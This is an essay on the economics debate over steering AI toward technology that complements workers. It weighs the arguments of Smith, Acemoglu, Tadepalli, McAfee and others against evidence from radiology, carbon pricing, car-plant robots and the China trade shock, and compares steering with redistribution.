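Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, infers from this that the organizers added the line about steering to get Acemoglu's signature. He may be right, but Acemoglu didn't say which part he changed, and Brynjolfsson had wanted the same thing for years. *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024) summarizes his case for technology that complements people and for equal taxes on capital and labor. The two economists disagree sharply about how much AI will raise productivity, but Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that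 "Erik and I actually agree on many things".

Smith's tactical reason for not signing was that the organizers might later publish specific policies and people would associate him with them. He also thinks steering is a bad idea. He argues that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or complement them, that no panel of experts is fit to choose, and that the present course may already be good for workers.

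### Can anyone foresee a technology's effect on jobs?

Smith gives the example of James Watt, who could not have predicted in 1765 most of the uses people would find for steam power, and so could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith adds that the more general-purpose a technology is, the less its inventors know about its uses, which makes AI an especially hard case.

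Even a correct forecast of how people will use a tool may not be enough to predict its effect on workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the effect on labor is a property of the economy, not of the technology. Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work, but they also led banks to open more branches, which employed more tellers. The iPhone did not imitate a teller, but it made mobile banking possible, so people stopped visiting branches and teller jobs disappeared. Fertilizer makes farm workers more productive without doing any of their tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

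These examples are a serious problem for certifying products as pro-worker, but less of a problem for predictions about a particular task in the near future. A bank could easily foresee that a cash machine would count out money and that tellers who did nothing else would be in trouble, but not how many branches it would open or that customers would one day bank by phone. A policy that depends on near-term predictions about tasks is much safer than one that depends on predicting these broader changes.

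### The radiologists

Smith gives the more recent example of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped invent modern AI. In 2016 Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now", because he expected AI to read medical images better than radiologists within about five years. Smith says radiologists' hiring and salaries boomed instead, because AI complemented their skills.

The data support the first half of that sentence. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, 4 percent more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the same period, so radiologists' purchasing power rose by about 9 percent. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital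 group that uses AI heavily, had over 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than when Hinton made his forecast.

It is much less clear that AI caused the boom. An aging population needs more scans, and a limited number of training places keeps radiologists scarce, so their pay could have risen without AI. In the Swedish screening trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. If it did the same everywhere, the number of scans would have to grow by 79 percent for radiologists to have as much reading as before.

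Reading images is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors. Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Part of his mistake was treating one task as the whole occupation. An economist who had listed radiologists' tasks in 2016 would probably have made a better forecast, though perhaps not a very precise one. The case is good evidence that inventors can badly misjudge how their work will affect an occupation, but weaker evidence that nobody could forecast it better.

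### Changing prices without choosing technologies

A government can avoid most of the forecasting problem by changing prices and letting companies respond. If Congress cut payroll taxes, employing people would become cheaper in every job, and no official would have to decide whether a particular AI tool complements workers. This is a good answer to Smith's claim that nobody is fit to choose, and to his description of steering as putting Acemoglu "and his friends in charge of AI development".

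The case for equal taxes also partly answers his suggestion that governments should do nothing. The tax code already favors machines over workers, so leaving it unchanged would not let the market decide on its own. People who distrust government interference have as much reason to want equal taxes as people who want governments to steer AI.

The best evidence on whether prices can redirect invention, and not just purchases, comes from energy. In 2005 the European Union began to require power stations and factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The rules covered only installations above a certain size, such as combustion plants over 20 megawatts, so some companies had to take part while very similar ones did not. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, matched covered companies with similar uncovered ones and compared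 their patents before and after the system began. They found that the permit system raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents.

That is fairly convincing evidence that a price can change what companies invent. But the companies in the system produced only a small part of Europe's low-carbon inventions, so the total rose by less than 1 percent. Permit prices were also low for much of the period, and a larger price difference would presumably have had a larger effect, as a study of the car industry in 80 countries suggests. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) found that companies facing higher fuel prices patented more electric and hybrid technology and less combustion-engine technology.

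Wages seem to influence invention in a similar way. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Acemoglu about his new research with Autor and two other economists, which found that a shortage of young people leads to more innovation and higher income per person. Acemoglu agreed that this was a more positive vision of automation, and said that societies still choose how to respond to a shortage. If expensive labor encourages companies to invent, as this research suggests, a policy that steers AI by making labor cheaper may discourage some useful inventions along with the so-so ones.

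A more basic limit of the comparison with energy is that nobody can measure how much expertise an AI tool will make obsolete, as an inspector can measure how much carbon dioxide a power station emits. The carbon price is therefore a much better precedent for taxing labor and capital equally, which doesn't require such a measurement, than for grants or prizes for pro-worker tools. Governments have long paid for research, including the work that led to the internet and GPS. But the think tank Economic Innovation Group points out in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that officials who review grant applications don't ask how an invention will affect demand for labor.

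Tadepalli divides the nine measures along similar lines. He thinks the ones meant to change AI itself, such as grants, prizes and public purchasing, can't work because nobody knows which tools to fund. He finds the ones that change market incentives "quite coherent", but says they are really redistribution. This is only partly right, because a payroll tax cut moves money toward workers but also changes which machines are worth buying, and therefore which are worth inventing.

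Grants and prizes need more defense, because Smith says a panel that chose between technologies would just add noise. Suppose the government spends $10 million on each of ten AI tools. A tool that complements workers brings them $30 million in benefits, and one that displaces them costs them $20 million. If officials choose at random and only half the tools help workers, the program loses $50 million after counting what the government spent. To break even, officials have to be right about six of the ten.

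The result changes if the government can test tools before funding them. If a $1 million trial can show whether a tool helps, testing ten tools costs $10 million, the government funds only the five good ones, and the program gains $90 million. This is why the subsidized demonstration projects Acemoglu proposed in July are more promising than a panel of forecasters. But a trial in ten companies can't measure what happens to wages once every competitor has the tool and prices fall, which Tadepalli considers decisive.

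### Jobs redesigned around robots

In Acemoglu's example of the car industry, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers created many new tasks when they introduced robots, and American ones did not. If this is right, the effect on workers depended on managers as well as on the robots, so it matters less that the robot's inventor couldn't forecast that effect.

Acemoglu gave no source for this on the podcast, but older research on car plants is consistent with it. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos reported that new production workers received about 380 hours of training in Japanese plants and 46 in American-owned plants in North America. Japanese companies trained workers in their North American plants for almost as long as in Japan, so the difference had more to do with management than national culture. Longer training doesn't prove that workers were given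 new tasks, but a company would have little reason to train people eight times as long for the same simple work.

Germany has better data on what happened to workers. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, followed local labor markets and individual workers from 1994 to 2014. In regions whose industries adopted many robots, new jobs in business services made up for the manufacturing jobs lost. Factory workers who already had jobs were no more likely to lose them, and many moved to a different occupation in the same plant. Young people bore the loss because factories offered them fewer new jobs, and labor's share of income still declined. These effects were much milder than the fall in employment and wages that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the United States.

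These cases weaken Smith's argument from Watt and Hinton, but they don't show that a government can produce the better outcome, because the managers who redesigned the jobs worked for private companies. Governments had some influence in Germany, where the law gives works councils a say and apprenticeships teach broad skills, but the study doesn't measure how much either contributed. If they did matter, governments should focus more on how employers introduce AI, by supporting training and giving workers a say, than on what developers invent.

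### Is the present course already good for workers?

Smith points out that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He also cites a study in which companies that adopt AI hire more than others in their industry. He concludes that today's AI may already complement people, and that a large intervention could easily make things worse.

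The hiring study supports that conclusion only weakly, since a company that adopts AI may grow at its competitors' expense, as French manufacturers with robots did. The overall employment rates are more persuasive. They fit the finding that displacement is not yet widespread, although a national average can hide a decline among beginners in the most exposed occupations. The replies about prices, patents and car plants don't refute Smith here, because they concern whether steering can work, not whether it is necessary. Showing that it is necessary requires evidence that the market favors automation too much, and there is little such evidence for AI.

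Acemoglu seems to expect more disruption than before. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade, twice the 5 percent of work in his published estimate. The two numbers may measure different things, since people can lose their jobs when AI takes over only part of the work.

Another argument for early action is that it would be useful whatever happens. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) considers that AI might hollow out jobs, change them gradually or create new ones, and argues that the case for starting to act now doesn't depend on knowing which. This is convincing for better employment data or help for displaced workers, but less so for steering, which could waste money if AI is already creating enough new work.

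Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also refused to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to "upstream governance", meaning rules that governments make before they know what the effects will be. He rewrote the statement to call instead for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". But legislatures rarely respond quickly. If companies replace many workers in three years and Congress needs five to agree on a program, the response will arrive after most of the damage. DeLong, who shares Smith's suspicion of vague calls to action, wasn't sure he would have refused to sign, but wanted "Thought first. Rough consensus second. Action third."

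### Who would decide

In October 2026, Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on X, and Joshua Gans answered them. In one, Acemoglu argued that if AI will transform every part of people's lives, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". He listed four reasons people give for leaving the decision to experts: politics is too polarized, citizens don't understand the technology well enough, competition will discipline the companies, and the people running them are responsible enough to be trusted. He found much of this unconvincing. He replied to the point about polarization that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

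That reply is hopeful, but recent American politics offers little support for it. It also seems to be in tension with what he told Cowen in July, that no regulator should decide which AI is pro-worker. The two positions are compatible if voters choose general goals and elected governments pursue them through taxes, public spending and labor law, without approving individual products. That would be ordinary economic policy, and it would give the public much less control over AI than his words about democratic institutions suggest.

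Gans agrees that the people who build AI impose their own choices on everyone else. A developer always has to decide what a model should aim for, and users may not notice the resulting bias. He cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without any public convention. But he rejects Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains until people understand it better. That proposal concerns accidents and security more than jobs. Gans thinks these limits would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a privileged few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people already do with one another's faults.

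His argument works best for tools that people choose for themselves. A teacher who dislikes an AI lesson planner can stop using it, but a call-center worker can't opt out when a manager installs a system that answers the calls. Free experimentation by companies doesn't give that worker a say in the decision. The economist John Cochrane is more skeptical of public control than Gans. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he cites Acemoglu's call for society to anticipate disruption as an example of the thinking he opposes. He asks who the "we" in such appeals is, and doubts that governments can foresee the consequences any better than anyone else.

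Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who wrote the report *We Can't Predict the Future of Work*, has repeatedly warned that heavy regulation could help China overtake the United States in AI. His warning is plausible for rules that slow down the most capable models, since a rival could use those models for military or commercial advantage. It has little to do with policy on payroll taxes or nurse practitioners. It applies partly to an automation tax, which could raise costs for American exporters. Acemoglu thinks China is ahead of the United States on one kind of AI he favors. He told Cowen that specialized models built on high-quality data for a particular field are more common there.

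Critics on the left have nearly the opposite complaint. They think Acemoglu wants the right things but doesn't explain how workers would get them. In August, Jacobin called his proposals for directing technology "all too vague". In a friendlier Jacobin review, *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), Gerard Di Trolio urges socialists to take Acemoglu's new book seriously, but wants a fuller account of class and how workers organize. He thinks the important question is how people create institutions and whose power those institutions protect.

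In *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism", 2026), a review in the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, Wang Yilin argues that workers won their gains through struggle and bargaining power. Acemoglu relies on public deliberation to bring about shared prosperity, but Wang doubts that discussion between such unequal parties can achieve it, and calls the program a new utopia.

The charge of vagueness is fair for the statement and partly fair for the February essay. The point about power is harder to answer. Acemoglu defines the working class as everyone who lives mainly from the labor market, which includes electricians, office workers and, at its edge, tenured professors. That is most of the population, so in principle it could win any election, but its members want different things from AI. For example, cheaper medical advice would help patients but might hurt doctors. Such a broad group finds it much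 harder to agree on a demand than a union of factory workers in one town does.

### Letting technology run and sharing the gains

Tadepalli wants economic policy to concentrate on redistribution. At its best, this avoids almost all the difficulties of steering. The government doesn't have to predict which jobs AI will affect, because it can see who has lost income and help them. Companies use the most productive technology, which leaves more to share. Redistribution can also help a displaced typist or translator whose expertise no policy could have saved.

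A rough calculation suggests that compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI could be affordable. If 10 percent of America's roughly 160 million workers lost their jobs and found new ones that paid $15,000 a year less, their combined loss would be $240 billion a year, or about 0.8 percent of a $30 trillion economy. Acemoglu's modest forecast is that AI will raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent over ten years, and even that gain would cover the loss, though not by much. If those 16 million people had each earned $60,000 and found no new work, the loss would be $960 billion a year, or 3.2 percent of the economy, and AI would have to produce much larger gains to cover it.

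The U.S. record is discouraging, however. Economists also expected the gains from trade with China to be large enough to compensate the people it hurt. The winners could have paid that compensation, but mostly they didn't. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Where imports from China rose by $1,000 per worker, annual household earnings fell by about $550 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by only $58 per person. Less than a dollar of that $58 came from the federal program for workers displaced by trade.

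Steering looks best when help for people who lose their work may never come. If more people keep valuable work, fewer need that help. They also keep their bargaining power, because an employer has to listen to workers it can't easily replace. People who live on transfers depend on taxpayers' goodwill, and a later government can cut the payments. This argument should appeal to Di Trolio and Wang, since it makes workers' power a reason to care about technology.

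But a government too weak or too divided to redistribute may also be unable to steer AI. If officials subsidize the wrong tools, they waste the money and may still have to support displaced workers, whereas a payment to someone who has lost a job at least reaches that person. The case for redistribution grows stronger as AI improves, as Korinek and Stiglitz also conclude.

Governments can both help displaced workers and steer AI toward complementing workers. Wage insurance could start paying automatically when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs, which would meet McAfee's demand for a quick response because Congress wouldn't have to agree on a new program each time. Lower taxes on wages, funded by higher taxes on capital, would do some of both, since workers would keep more of their pay and companies would have less reason to replace them.
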